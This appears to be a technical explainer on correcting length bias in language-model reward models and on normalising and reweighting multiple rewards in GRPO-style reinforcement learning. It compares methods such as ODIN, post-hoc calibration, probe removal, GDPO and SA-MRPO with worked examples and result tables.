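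Developers can also use existing test sets. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses JudgeBiasBench, which has a subset for length, and the hard setting of RM-Bench, in which the correct answer is always plainer in style than the wrong one. A reward model that scores plainer answers higher regardless of quality would do well in that setting, so developers should add pairs in which the longer or more elaborate answer is the right choice.

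## Removing length from a reward model

A developer can correct length bias in a reward model in three ways. Extra loss terms during training can keep length out of the score. After scoring, a statistical correction can subtract the effect of length. The developer can also edit the trained network so that its internal representation of verbosity no longer affects the score.

The simplest alternative is a fixed penalty, r − α · length. It takes one line of code, but α must suit the reward model's scale, and scales vary widely. On the RewardBench 2 benchmark, Fein and colleagues measured an average gap between good and bad answers of 10.7 points for Skywork-Qwen-8B and 2.8 points for the AllenAI model. A penalty of one point per 1,000 characters would therefore be mild for the Skywork model and severe for the AllenAI model.

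### Two heads during training

A reward model usually ends in a linear layer, called a head, that turns the network's internal representation of an answer into one score. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave the same network two heads, r_Q for quality and r_L for length. The sum of the two has to predict people's choices. If the labeller preferred answer a to answer b, the ranking loss is

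−log σ( r_Q(a) + r_L(a) − r_Q(b) − r_L(b) )

This is the usual Bradley-Terry loss with the score split in two. A second loss steers length into one of the heads:

|ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length)

Here ρ is the Pearson correlation across the answers in a training batch. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality head's correlation with length is 0 and the length head's is 1. The length head can then fit the choices that length predicts, while the quality head fits the rest. A third term, the absolute dot product of the two heads' weights, encourages them to use different parts of the representation. A quality head with all its weights at zero would satisfy both extra terms, so Chen and colleagues normalise the weights to prevent this. After training, they discard the length head and use r_Q as the reward.

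The model was trained on about 22,000 examples from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked. Kendall's rank correlation between score and length was 0.42 for an ordinary reward model and 0.01 for the quality head. Accuracy on held-out pairs fell from 70.1% with the ordinary model to 69.2% with the quality head. But people had preferred the longer answer in 66% of the pairs, so a rule that always picked the longer one would have been nearly as accurate as either model.

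On pairs where people preferred the longer answer, accuracy fell from 86.8% with the ordinary model to 82.4% with the quality head, and on pairs where they preferred the shorter one, it rose from 39.3% to 45.4%. These figures imply that the quality head still picked the longer answer in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary model and 66% for the people. A correlation of zero between reward and length across a batch of mixed prompts therefore did not stop the reward model from favouring the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

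The policies trained on the quality head improved. Chen and colleagues trained many policies with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler algorithm that needs no extra network for its baseline. GPT-4 compared their answers to 300 open-ended prompts with those of the starting model. Because GPT-4 may favour long answers, the team plotted each policy's result against its average length and compared the Pareto fronts. At average lengths of 210 tokens or more, ODIN's front was higher than the ordinary reward model's, even though the ordinary model had a tuned length penalty, limits on extreme rewards and a larger search over settings.

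Eight students also compared ODIN policies with length-penalty policies whose responses had a similar average length, using 60 prompts at each of three lengths. They preferred ODIN at all three, by a wider margin when responses were longer. The study was small, but matching the lengths removes the most obvious source of error.

Training ODIN takes little more compute than training an ordinary reward model, and it adds no settings to the reinforcement learning stage. But it requires the preference data and a new training run, so it can't correct a reward model that someone else has already trained.

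### Correcting the scores after training

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, need only a set of answers with their lengths and scores. They assume that each score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends on length alone:

r(x, y) = r*(x, y) + b(length of y)

They also assume that average quality is the same at every length. Any trend in the average score as length increases must then be bias, and subtracting it leaves the true reward, apart from a constant.

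Locally weighted regression is used to estimate the trend. For each answer, the method takes the answers closest to it in length (a third of the dataset by default), gives the nearest ones the most weight and fits a straight line through their scores. The value of the line at the answer's own length is the estimate of b. The method then repeats the fit three times with less weight on outliers. Because each length gets its own line, the result is a smooth curve that can rise steeply for short answers and flatten for long ones.

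Suppose that the curve has the values in the third column for three invented answers to one prompt:

| Answer | Original score | Value of the curve | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 500 characters | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| B, 1,000 characters | 2.3 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| C, 2,000 characters | 2.5 | 2.4 | 0.1 |

C originally had the highest score, but an average answer of its length scores nearly as high. After the correction, B ranks first and C last.

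The method corrected 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on a single processor, and a few hundred scored answers are enough to fit a useful curve. Across 33 reward models, it raised the average score on RewardBench, an earlier version of RewardBench 2, by about 2.9 points. Applying a fixed length penalty before the regression raised the average by 3.11 points. Five models got worse with the regression alone, by about one point at most.

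RewardBench overstates the benefit of any method that removes a preference for long answers, because always choosing the shorter answer gets 60% of its pairs right, and 90% in its subset of difficult chat prompts. Huang and colleagues found the largest average gain when they subtracted 1.4 times the curve, which overcorrects in favour of short answers.

Their training experiment is better evidence. For each of about 60,000 prompts, they took five answers that other researchers had already sampled from the policy, scored them, and used the best and the worst as a preference pair for DPO. They tested all four combinations of two policies and two reward models. The correction made the trained models' answers 15–24% shorter and raised their length-controlled win rate by 7 to 10 percentage points. This win rate is how often GPT-4 prefers a model's answers to those of a fixed opponent, after a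 statistical adjustment for length. In two of the combinations, a well-chosen fixed penalty of 0.001 reward points per character gave much of the same benefit, coming within about two percentage points of the correction's win rate.

In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues object that earlier methods either don't characterise the form of the length bias or assume one. Their own method fits the form. The locally weighted curve can already take quite varied shapes, and its stronger assumption is that the same curve holds for every prompt.

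### Removing a direction inside the model

A neural network represents an answer internally as a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Fein and colleagues look for the direction in this space that separates verbose answers from concise ones. They take the representation h just before the final head, average it over verbose correct answers and over concise correct answers to the same mathematics questions, and subtract one average from the other. Scaling the difference to length 1 gives the direction p, which they call a probe. The repaired model then scores

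h_null = h − (p · h) p

in place of h. The dot product p · h measures how far the answer lies in the verbose direction, and the formula sets that quantity to zero.

If the head is linear with weights w, the effect on the score is easy to work out:

new score = old score − (w · p)(p · h)

The factor w · p measures how much the reward model's score changes with verbosity. It is positive in a model that rewards padding and negative in one that penalizes it, so the same operation corrects a bias in either direction. For example, suppose w · p is −0.5, and p · h is 4 for a verbose answer and 1 for a concise one. The bias lowers the verbose answer's score by 2 points and the concise one's by 0.5, and the operation adds these amounts back.

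Removing length works well for the newer reward models, which had been giving lower scores to correct solutions that were verbose. The table shows how often each model scored a correct solution above an incorrect one, before and after length was removed.

| Reward model | Correct answer verbose | Correct answer concise |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 71.0% → 81.4% | 84.9% → 84.5% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 56.2% → 75.5% | 81.2% → 81.9% |
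| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 67.5% → 75.9% | 79.3% → 78.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 67.7% → 69.8% | 75.2% → 75.3% |
| DeBERTa | 83.7% → 46.6% | 49.5% → 45.8% |

For the first three models, the repair closed most of the gap between verbose and concise answers, with almost no loss on the concise ones. The small gain for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant. DeBERTa had been relying on length and fell to about chance, because a repair cannot recover a judgement that the model never learned.

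On RewardBench 2, average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models lost no accuracy, while the AllenAI model lost 1.9 points. Fein and colleagues call the repaired models no worse than the originals, but their test counted any loss of up to five points as "no worse", and five points is about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard.

Removing a single direction from a reward model does not always remove all of its information about verbosity. After removing one, Fein and colleagues trained a classifier to tell verbose answers from concise ones using what was left. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 0.51 on the AllenAI model but 0.77 on Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, so the smaller model still contained a good deal of information about verbosity that could affect its reward scores.

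The repair needs access to the model's weights and a set of contrasting answers, but no preference labels or retraining. Once the developer has the direction, the extra computation for each answer is negligible.

### Correlation across prompts and within them

Lamparth and colleagues tested the score correction and the probe with best-of-N selection, in which a model generates N answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. A small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, wrote 64 answers to each prompt from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The team fitted both methods on one group of prompts and tested them on another, using the same five reward models as in the table above.

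Judged by the pooled correlation, which puts the answers to all prompts together, the score correction worked almost perfectly. The average size of the correlation between reward and length on AlpacaEval fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N selection never compares answers to different prompts. Lamparth and colleagues therefore also computed the correlation separately among the 64 answers to each prompt and averaged the results:

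| Reward model | No repair | Score correction | Probe removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 |

The score correction reversed the sign of the correlation for all three Skywork models and strengthened the correlation for three of the five models. The average absolute correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116, while probe removal reduced it to 0.035.

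A small example shows how the pooled correlation can vanish while a bias appears within each prompt. A reward model scores two answers to a simple question and two to a question that calls for an essay. It gives both answers to the same question the same score, so it has no length bias within either prompt. For simplicity, the correction fits a single straight line to the four points.

| Answer | Tokens | Score | Value of the line | Corrected score |
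|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple question, shorter | 100 | 1 | 0.88 | +0.12 |
| Simple question, longer | 200 | 1 | 1.16 | −0.16 |
| Essay question, shorter | 800 | 3 | 2.84 | +0.16 |
| Essay question, longer | 900 | 3 | 3.12 | −0.12 |

Before the correction, the pooled correlation between length and score is strongly positive, but only because the essay answers are longer and happen to score higher. After the correction, it is exactly zero. However, the shorter answer to each question now scores 0.28 points higher than the longer one, so a policy trained on these scores would learn to write less.

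A reward model learns only from comparisons of answers to the same prompt, so differences in its scores between prompts aren't meaningful. GRPO also compares rollouts within a prompt, so the correlation between length and reward within each prompt is the one that matters in training.

On GSM8K the error went the other way. The score correction raised the within-prompt correlations of the four newer models from close to zero to between +0.07 and +0.15. A plausible reason is that hard problems lead to long answers that often fail and score badly. The pooled curve then slopes downwards, so subtracting it gives a bonus to the longer answers to any given problem.

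The effects on the selected answers were mostly small. On GSM8K, the share of correct selections averaged 62.1% without a repair, 61.2% with the score correction and 62.8% with probe removal. The AllenAI model lost the most, falling from 71.5% to 67.9% with the score correction. On AlpacaEval, selections made with the score correction won 48.2% to 51.2% of length-controlled comparisons against selections made without it. Selections made with probe removal won 51.5% to 54.4% for four models but only 46.2% for the AllenAI model, even though probe removal had brought that model's within-prompt correlation close to zero.

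Lamparth and Fein both worked on the probe method, so this was not an independent comparison. They kept the score correction at its default strength, as Huang and colleagues had done. Neither point affects the main finding, because the pooled and within-prompt correlations come from the same scores. However, a policy trained with reinforcement learning could exploit a remaining bias further than best-of-N selection among 64 samples can.

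A developer could probably fix the fault in the score correction by subtracting each prompt's average score and average length before fitting the curve. In the example, both questions then have a score difference of zero and a length difference of 100 tokens, so the fitted line is flat and the correction changes nothing. Lamparth and colleagues define a centred correction of this kind, which is unaffected by shifts between prompts. It would still apply the same curve to every prompt, so it would go wrong where the effect of length differs between kinds of request.

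### Choosing a repair

When a reward model's interface returns only scores, the score correction is the natural choice, preferably in its centred form. The developer should fit it on rollouts from the policy, several per prompt, and refit it during training, because the relation between reward and length can keep changing as the policy's answers change, as Chen and colleagues point out. Huang and colleagues tested the correction only on a fixed set of answers. They also showed with GPT-4 that it works on an LLM judge that gives probabilities for its verdicts.

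When a developer has access to the weights, probe removal has worked better on current reward models, particularly those that penalise long answers. How well it works depends on the contrasting answers used to build the probe. Fein and colleagues built a new probe for AlpacaEval instead of reusing the one from mathematics, so a developer will probably need one for each broad kind of task. The padding pairs from a length-bias test can supply the answers, if the developer holds some back to check the result.

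A team that is training its own reward model anyway can add the ODIN losses. The original loss measures correlation across a batch, so it would make sense to replace it with the correlation between the score difference and the length difference within each pair. Chen and colleagues did not try this, but it targets the length preference that their quality head retained.

All of these methods can remove useful information from the reward. If longer answers in the sample really are better by half a point, the score correction deducts that half point as bias. ODIN's length loss likewise discourages the quality head from using any feature that rises with length, such as completeness. Bu and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Lamparth and colleagues, tested balanced training data and a two-head model. Both reduced the correlation between reward and length, but also lowered overall accuracy and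 more than doubled the error rate on prompts for which people preferred the longer answer.

The original probe is safer in this respect because it contrasts verbose and concise answers that are all correct. For AlpacaEval, where correctness is harder to define, Fein and colleagues contrasted the two longest of 64 answers to each prompt with the two shortest. Those answers may differ in completeness as well as padding. This could be one reason the AllenAI model chose worse answers after the repair, although the length adjustment in the win rate may also have contributed.

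A developer can limit the damage by removing only part of the effect. Huang and colleagues multiply the curve by a constant γ before subtracting it, so 0 leaves the scores unchanged and 1 subtracts the whole curve. Fein and colleagues can scale the projection in the same way. In one of the DPO experiments, the length-controlled win rate rose fairly steadily from 41.8% at γ = 0 to 46.4% at 0.4 and 51.4% at 1, so a γ of 0.4 brought about half of the gain.

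To choose how strongly to correct for length, the developer needs pairs in which the longer answer only adds padding and pairs in which it is more complete. The right setting is the weakest correction that brings the padding bias close to zero, as long as accuracy on the completeness pairs does not fall. If accuracy falls before the bias is close to zero, the reward model does not distinguish detail from padding well enough and needs better training data. Even a correction that passes both tests can lead the policy to exploit a different bias, such as a preference for confident answers, and only a check of the trained policy will reveal this.

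## Scaling and reweighting rewards during training

Even when every reward is sound, the training algorithm affects how much each one influences the policy. GRPO sums the weighted rewards, then rescales the total within each group of rollouts. As a result, the reward that varies most has the most influence, and quite different responses can get the same advantage. MO-GRPO (September 2025) and GDPO (January 2026) rescale each reward before adding them. Later methods also change the weights during training.

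### What GRPO does to a sum

A theorem by Ichihara and colleagues describes how a reward's spread determines its influence. For a very large group of rollouts, the correlation between one reward R_i and the advantage A is

Corr(R_i, A) = (σ_i² + X_i) / (σ σ_i)

Here σ_i is the standard deviation of R_i within the group, σ is the standard deviation of the total reward within the group, and X_i is the sum of the covariances between R_i and the other rewards. If the rewards are uncorrelated, X_i is zero and the formula reduces to σ_i/σ.

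If a policy gives a short enough answer half the time and a correct one 5% of the time, and the two rewards have equal weights, the standard deviation is 0.5 for the length reward and 0.22 for the correctness reward. If the rewards are independent, their total has a standard deviation of 0.55, and the advantage has a correlation of 0.92 with the length reward and 0.40 with the correctness reward. On hard problems the correct answers are often long, which makes the covariance between the two rewards negative. If every correct answer is long, the advantage's correlation with the correctness reward drops to 0.21.

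The loss of distinctions is easiest to see in a group of two rollouts with two rewards that are each 0 or 1, for which Liu and colleagues list all the possible totals. If one rollout earns nothing and the other earns one reward, the totals are 0 and 1 and the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the second rollout earns both rewards, the totals are 0 and 2, but the advantages are still −0.71 and +0.71. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which doubles when the gap between the totals doubles, so it reinforces a response that satisfies both objectives no more strongly than one that satisfies only one.

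### Normalising each reward first

MO-GRPO computes a separate advantage for every reward and adds the results:

A = Σ_i (R_i − mean(R_i)) / std(R_i)

Each term now has the same spread. Ichihara and colleagues prove that with K uncorrelated rewards, each reward's correlation with the advantage is 1/√K, whatever its original scale. For the policy above, this correlation is 0.71 for both length and correctness.

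Their own example has three responses and two rewards. The advantages below use the standard deviation that divides by the group size. (The GRPO values printed in the paper are different and do not follow from its inputs.)

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| R₂ | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| GRPO on the sum | −1.26 | +0.07 | +1.19 |
| Each reward normalised | −0.30 | +0.46 | −0.16 |

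GRPO ranks the third response first because it has the highest R₁, and R₂ has almost no effect. Normalising the rewards separately puts the second response first, because it is average on R₁ and good on R₂. GRPO's ranking is correct if a point of R₁ is worth as much as a point of R₂, since the third response scores 0.40 higher than the second on R₁ and only 0.08 lower on R₂. But if the scales are arbitrary, as they are for most learned rewards, there is no reason for the reward with the wider scale to determine the ranking.

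Separate normalisation also makes the result independent of units. Multiplying a reward by ten or adding a constant changes nothing, which is convenient when two reward models have very different score ranges. It also creates a trap for developers, because a weight written into the reward function cancels out. The weight has to multiply the normalised advantage, as it does in GDPO:

A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + w_nA_n

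GDPO then subtracts the mean of these sums over the whole training batch and divides by their standard deviation. This step keeps the size of the updates stable as the developer adds rewards. Liu and colleagues found that some runs failed to converge without it.

In GRPO, the weight on length has no effect in a group with no correct answer. GDPO fixes this by applying the weight after normalisation. The advantage in such a group is then proportional to the weight, and the batch step divides it by a number that all groups share. A low weight on length therefore weakens these updates, as long as correctness varies in other groups.

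Separate normalisation also gives rarer successes larger advantages. If a share p of the rollouts earns a right-or-wrong reward, each success gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) on that reward. This is 1 at p = 0.5 and 4.4 at p = 0.05. With the policy above, a correct but long answer gets 4.4 − 1 = 3.4, while a wrong but short one gets −0.2 + 1 = 0.8. Under GRPO both would get 0.8, because their total rewards are equal.

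GDPO still leaves some ties. In a plain-language summary for ICML 2026, Liu and colleagues describe an accurate but verbose response and a brief but wrong one that get identical scores under GRPO. If these are the only two rollouts in the group and the rewards have equal weights, GDPO also gives both an advantage of zero, because the two normalised rewards are opposites and cancel. This happens in every group where each rollout earns exactly one of two right-or-wrong rewards, including a three-rollout example for which the GDPO paper reports non-zero advantages.

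### Comparisons between GDPO and GRPO

In the tool-calling experiment, Liu and colleagues trained each model five times with each method and averaged the results:

| Model | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, GDPO | Correct format, GRPO | Correct format, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 30.2% | 32.8% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39.2% | 40.9% | 81.6% | 82.2% |

The gains are modest, but both objectives improved for both models.

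Liu and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Totals of 0 and 2 then give advantages of −1 and +1, while totals of 0 and 1 give −0.5 and +0.5, which restores the lost distinction. But the 1.5-billion-parameter model never learned the format (0% of its outputs were correctly formatted), and its accuracy was 29.3%, slightly lower than with ordinary GRPO. They attributed this to unstable training. The reward scales may have contributed, since the correctness reward had six times the range of the format reward. When all rollouts in a group are equally correct, ordinary GRPO scales up any difference in format to a full-sized advantage. Without the division, that difference stays small compared with the updates from groups in which correctness varies.

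Ichihara and colleagues also tested leaving out the division when training Llama-3.2-3B to translate. An LLM judge preferred the trained model's Japanese to the original model's in 42.6% of cases, compared with 35.6% for GRPO and 68.8% for MO-GRPO. For Chinese, the rate was 28.3%, lower than GRPO's 33.2%.

In the mathematics experiment, GDPO exceeded the 4,000-token limit less often than GRPO in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Its accuracy was higher in ten of them, lower in four and equal in one. Averaged over the five benchmarks, GDPO was 3.2 points more accurate for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but only 0.6 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.3 for Qwen3-4B. The clearest gains were on AIME, where GRPO had lowered accuracy most.

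Under GDPO, the policy still optimized the easy reward first. With the smallest model, correctness initially fell, as it had under GRPO, but then recovered further and kept rising until the end of the run. Lowering the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on length under GDPO either.

Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) at Apple found a much larger difference in *BalCapRL*. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to describe images, with rewards for accurate statements, coverage of a reference description and quality of language. When they normalised each reward separately, a benchmark score for correct and complete descriptions rose from 43.3 to 52.0. With GRPO on the summed reward, the score fell to 38.0 and the average description shrank from 131 to 96 words or tokens. Two other benchmarks showed the same pattern. These rewards vary continuously, so exact ties are rare, and the rewards'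 unequal influence is a more likely cause of the difference than lost distinctions between descriptions. The comparison covers only one model.

MO-GRPO's results in translation partly reflect flaws in the rewards. For Llama's translations into Chinese, Ichihara and colleagues report judge preferences of 71.7% with MO-GRPO and 33.2% with GRPO. Adding a penalty for the wrong language raised these to 74.0% and 71.5%. Most of MO-GRPO's advantage had come from exploiting a faulty readability measure less, and ordinary GRPO did nearly as well with a better measure.

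Balancing two conflicting rewards can also leave both nearly unchanged. In the experiment that paired a reward model favouring long answers with a reward for matching a reference length, MO-GRPO changed Qwen's reward model score from 5.55 to 5.51 and its length reward from 0.42 to 0.44. Ichihara and colleagues consider staying close to the original model the best outcome here. MO-GRPO avoided the loss of length control that occurred under GRPO, but this result is weak evidence that the method can improve both objectives.

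### When GDPO did worse

Other teams have found smaller benefits from GDPO, and in one case a collapse. In *GD2PO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three models to call tools, with rewards for correctness and for longer reasoning. Averaged over five runs, accuracy was 50.9% with GDPO and 51.5% with GRPO for the smallest model, 61.6% and 61.2% for the middle one, and 55.4% and 57.1% for the largest. The length reward was at or near its maximum throughout. When the team added a format reward, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO by 7.6 points for the smallest model and 3.8 points for the largest, but the two were level for the middle one.

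The collapse occurred in mathematics. In *DVAO*, Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) trained two base models (not yet tuned to follow instructions) with the same kind of rewards and the same 4,000-token limit as in the GDPO experiments. The table gives averages over five benchmarks.

| Method | Accuracy, 4B | Within limit, 4B | Accuracy, 8B | Within limit, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.8% | 90.4% | 33.3% | 94.3% |
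| GRPO on the summed reward | 39.0% | 96.4% | 46.3% | 98.7% |
| Separate normalisation, no batch step | 38.8% | 96.2% | 45.4% | 98.8% |
| GDPO | 13.4% | 97.8% | 14.7% | 100.0% |
| DVAO | 42.2% | 99.9% | 47.5% | 99.9% |

Models trained with GDPO met the length limit but lost about half of their original accuracy. Separate normalisation without the batch step did about as well as GRPO, which suggests that the batch step caused the loss. But in the same paper's tool-calling experiment, training a 7-billion-parameter model without the batch step lowered its accuracy from 47.8% to 44.3%, while GDPO raised it to 60.1%. Jiang and colleagues report one result per method, so an unlucky run or a difference in implementation could explain either failure. Developers who switch to GDPO should still compare accuracy with the starting model's early in training, because a high length reward would hide a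 similar loss.

DVAO multiplies each normalised reward's weight by that reward's standard deviation in the group, so rewards that vary more count more. This undoes the separate normalisation, so DVAO ranks the rollouts within a group exactly as GRPO does, ties included. Only the size of the advantages differs, because DVAO's advantages shrink when the rewards conflict. Its good results are therefore a reason to doubt that GRPO's main problem is losing distinctions between rollouts, and the size of the updates may matter as much.

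### The cost of equal influence

An objective that the policy has almost mastered should need little further attention. With separate normalisation, it keeps its full influence for as long as any rollout in the group still fails it. If 15 of 16 rollouts are short enough, the average length reward is 0.94 and the standard deviation is 0.24. The one long rollout gets a length advantage of

(0 − 0.9375) / 0.242 = −3.87

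and each short one gets +0.26. The calculation that favours a rare success also punishes a rare failure.

Suppose that 8 of the 16 answers are correct, and that the long answer is one of them:

| Rollouts | GRPO on the sum | Each reward normalised |
|---|---|---|
| 7 correct and short | +1.13 | +1.26 |
| 1 correct and long | −0.88 | −2.87 |
| 8 wrong and short | −0.88 | −0.74 |

GRPO scores the long correct answer no higher than a short wrong one. Separate normalisation penalises it almost four times as heavily as a short wrong one. If the problem needed a long solution, training would discourage the behaviour that solved it.

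GD2PO avoids this push by discarding every rollout whose normalised rewards have opposite signs, which in this group leaves only the seven short correct answers. In the tool-calling experiment with two rewards, it was 1.3 to 1.7 points more accurate than the better of GRPO and GDPO. For all three models, that gain was smaller than the standard deviation between GD2PO's runs (1.6 to 5 points). GD2PO could also discard every correct answer to a problem whose correct answers are all long. The experiment did not test this, because its length reward favoured longer reasoning.

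### Reducing the weight of a saturated objective

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, take the policy's progress into account directly. Their method, SA-MRPO, measures the saturation s of each objective as its average reward over the batch, scaled so that 0 is the lowest possible reward and 1 the highest. It then replaces the developer's weight w with

w · (1 − s)^γ

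and otherwise works like GDPO. The exponent γ controls how quickly an objective loses weight as it approaches its maximum. At γ = 0 the weights never change and the method is GDPO.

If the batch averages match the group in the table, saturation is 0.94 for length and 0.5 for correctness. At γ = 0.75 the weights become 0.125 and 0.595. The long correct answer now gets

0.595 × 1 − 0.125 × 3.87 = +0.11

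before the batch step, so training reinforces it slightly. The short wrong answers get −0.56. Wang and colleagues derive the exponent at which such a reversal happens, and for this rollout it is 0.65.

A little algebra shows which exponents are large enough in general. When a share p of the rollouts meets a right-or-wrong objective, the weighted penalty for failing it is

(1 − p)^γ · √(p / (1 − p)) = √p · (1 − p)^(γ − ½)

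When γ is below 0.5, the penalty still grows without limit as p approaches 1. At 0.5 it levels off at 1, and above 0.5 it eventually shrinks to zero. This assumes the group has the same average as the batch.

The rule does not address the start of training, when an easy objective may be far from saturated. On AIME, the seven-billion-parameter model in the GDPO experiments initially kept 14% of its answers within the length limit and got 55% right. With those averages and γ = 0.75, SA-MRPO would give length 1.6 times the weight of correctness, because the formula measures how much of each reward is still missing and not how hard it is to get.

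### How well SA-MRPO works

In the main mathematics comparison, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with three and seven billion parameters and tested them on five benchmarks. SA-MRPO was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons. The largest gain was on AIME, from 11.5% to 16.5% for the larger model. No more than 1.7% of SA-MRPO's answers exceeded 4,000 tokens on any benchmark, though that share was higher than GDPO's in ten comparisons. They trained each configuration only once, so most of the individual differences, often a point or less, could be due to chance.

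A separate experiment with the seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 used two or three runs per method. The length reward was at its maximum up to 1,024 tokens and fell to zero at 2,048. SAW, one of the methods compared, sets each reward's weight based on how much that reward varies relative to its average.

| Method | AIME | MATH | Average, four benchmarks | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
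| Before training | 50.0% | 60.0% | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GDPO | 22.2% | 70.9% | 42.6% | 487 |
| GD2PO | 15.0% | 68.7% | 39.5% | 478 |
| DVAO | 11.1% | 71.5% | 40.0% | 508 |
| SAW | 25.6% | 75.1% | 47.4% | 855 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 | 28.3% | 77.0% | 49.9% | 856 |

SA-MRPO had the highest average, and it was the only method to exceed the original model's. The standard deviation between its two runs was 2.1 points, so its leads over SAW and the original model are uncertain. (GRPO averaged 33.2%, but its reward also included format and KL terms, which makes the comparison unfair.)

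Every method lost a large part of the original model's accuracy on AIME, the hardest benchmark, and SA-MRPO lost 21.7 points. SA-MRPO's higher average comes from easier problems. A developer who cares about hard problems would reject all of these models or allow longer answers.

On held-out problems from the training source, SA-MRPO raised average correctness from GDPO's 0.448 to 0.533 but lowered the average length reward from 0.997 to 0.923. Under the developer's own equal weights, SA-MRPO's policy is hardly better, with a total reward of 1.456 against 1.445 for GDPO. It gave up some length reward for more correctness, a trade most developers would prefer. A lower fixed weight on length might have had a similar effect, but Wang and colleagues report no GDPO run with one.

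In coding experiments that rewarded passing tests and running without errors, models trained with SA-MRPO passed more tests than those trained with GDPO on three of four benchmarks, by 0.6 to 2.3 points. On the fourth, they passed fewer tests and produced more programs with errors.

The best exponent γ depends on the setting. In single runs with the three-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 26.4% at γ = 0, 28.0% at 0.5 and 27.6% at 1. In the DeepSeek experiment, correctness kept rising as γ increased to 1, while the length reward fell. Values between 0.5 and 0.75 are a reasonable starting point.

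### When a reward is unreliable

A method that sets weights from observed rewards can react to errors in those rewards. To test this, Wang and colleagues set the length reward to zero for a fixed 10% or 30% of responses, regardless of their length. Without this corruption, training raised Qwen2.5-3B's correctness from 21% by about 10 to 12 percentage points. The table shows how many percentage points the corruption changed final correctness by.

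| Method | 10% corrupted | 30% corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| GDPO | −0.2 | −5.9 |
| DVAO | −0.2 | −10.2 |
| SAW | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.25 | −0.1 | −2.7 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 | +0.1 | −2.1 |

With 30% of the length rewards randomly set to zero, DVAO lost nearly all its gains from training. The random zeros make the length reward vary more, so DVAO gives it more weight. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this risk for rewards whose variance comes from noise.

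SA-MRPO held up better, but the corruption affects it too. If 30% of the length rewards are always zero, the average cannot exceed 0.7. At γ = 0.75, length then keeps at least 41% of its original weight, even when every answer is already short enough. The same happens without corruption when a limit is too tight for some prompts, because the average reward again stays below its maximum. Each result in the table comes from a single run, so the small differences at 10% mean little.

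The saturation formula also needs a known minimum and maximum. A test suite or a token limit provides these, but a typical reward model's scores have neither. A developer would have to choose bounds, perhaps from the range of scores early in training, and would get misleading weights if the policy's scores later moved outside them.

Logging the average and within-group standard deviation of each reward separately helps with any of these methods. If the standard deviations differ greatly, normalising the rewards separately may help, and if a reward's average is close to its maximum, reducing its weight may help. Neither change alters which behaviour each reward favours, so with a positive weight on the length reward, a short wrong answer still gets a higher advantage than a long wrong one in the same group, unless a filter such as GD2PO's removes it.

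## Paying for the easy objective only when the hard one is met

A developer can stop short wrong answers from earning anything by paying the length reward only for correct answers. Liu and colleagues give the general rule for such a conditional reward. The easy reward counts if the hard reward is at least t, and otherwise it is zero. When correctness is scored 0 or 1, t is 1, and the four possible outcomes rank as follows:

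correct and short (1 + w) > correct and long (1) > wrong and short (0) = wrong and long (0)

Take the hard problem from earlier, which the policy solves 30% of the time with a long answer and 10% of the time with a short one. With a length reward of 1, the expected totals are

| Length reward | Long answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | 0.30 | 0.10 + 1 = 1.10 |
| Only if correct | 0.30 | 0.10 × (1 + 1) = 0.20 |

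Under the condition, short answers win only if 0.10 × (1 + w) exceeds 0.30, so w has to be above 2. Without it, 0.20 was enough. The break-even weight is now the ratio of the two success rates minus one, where before it was their difference. For the four invented problems used earlier, the change looks like this:

| Problem | Long answer correct | Short answer correct | Break-even w, unconditional | Break-even w, conditional |
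|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 98% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Moderate | 80% | 45% | 0.35 | 0.78 |
| Hard | 30% | 10% | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| Almost out of reach | 2% | 1% | 0.01 | 1.00 |

At w = 0.10, the best policy now answers briefly only on the routine problem, which is probably what the developer wanted. But the condition does not make every weight safe. At w = 1, a short answer to the moderate problem earns 0.90 and a long one 0.80, so the best policy answers briefly and loses 35 points of accuracy. Liu and colleagues therefore overstate the effect when they write that the condition forces the model to maximise the more important reward first.

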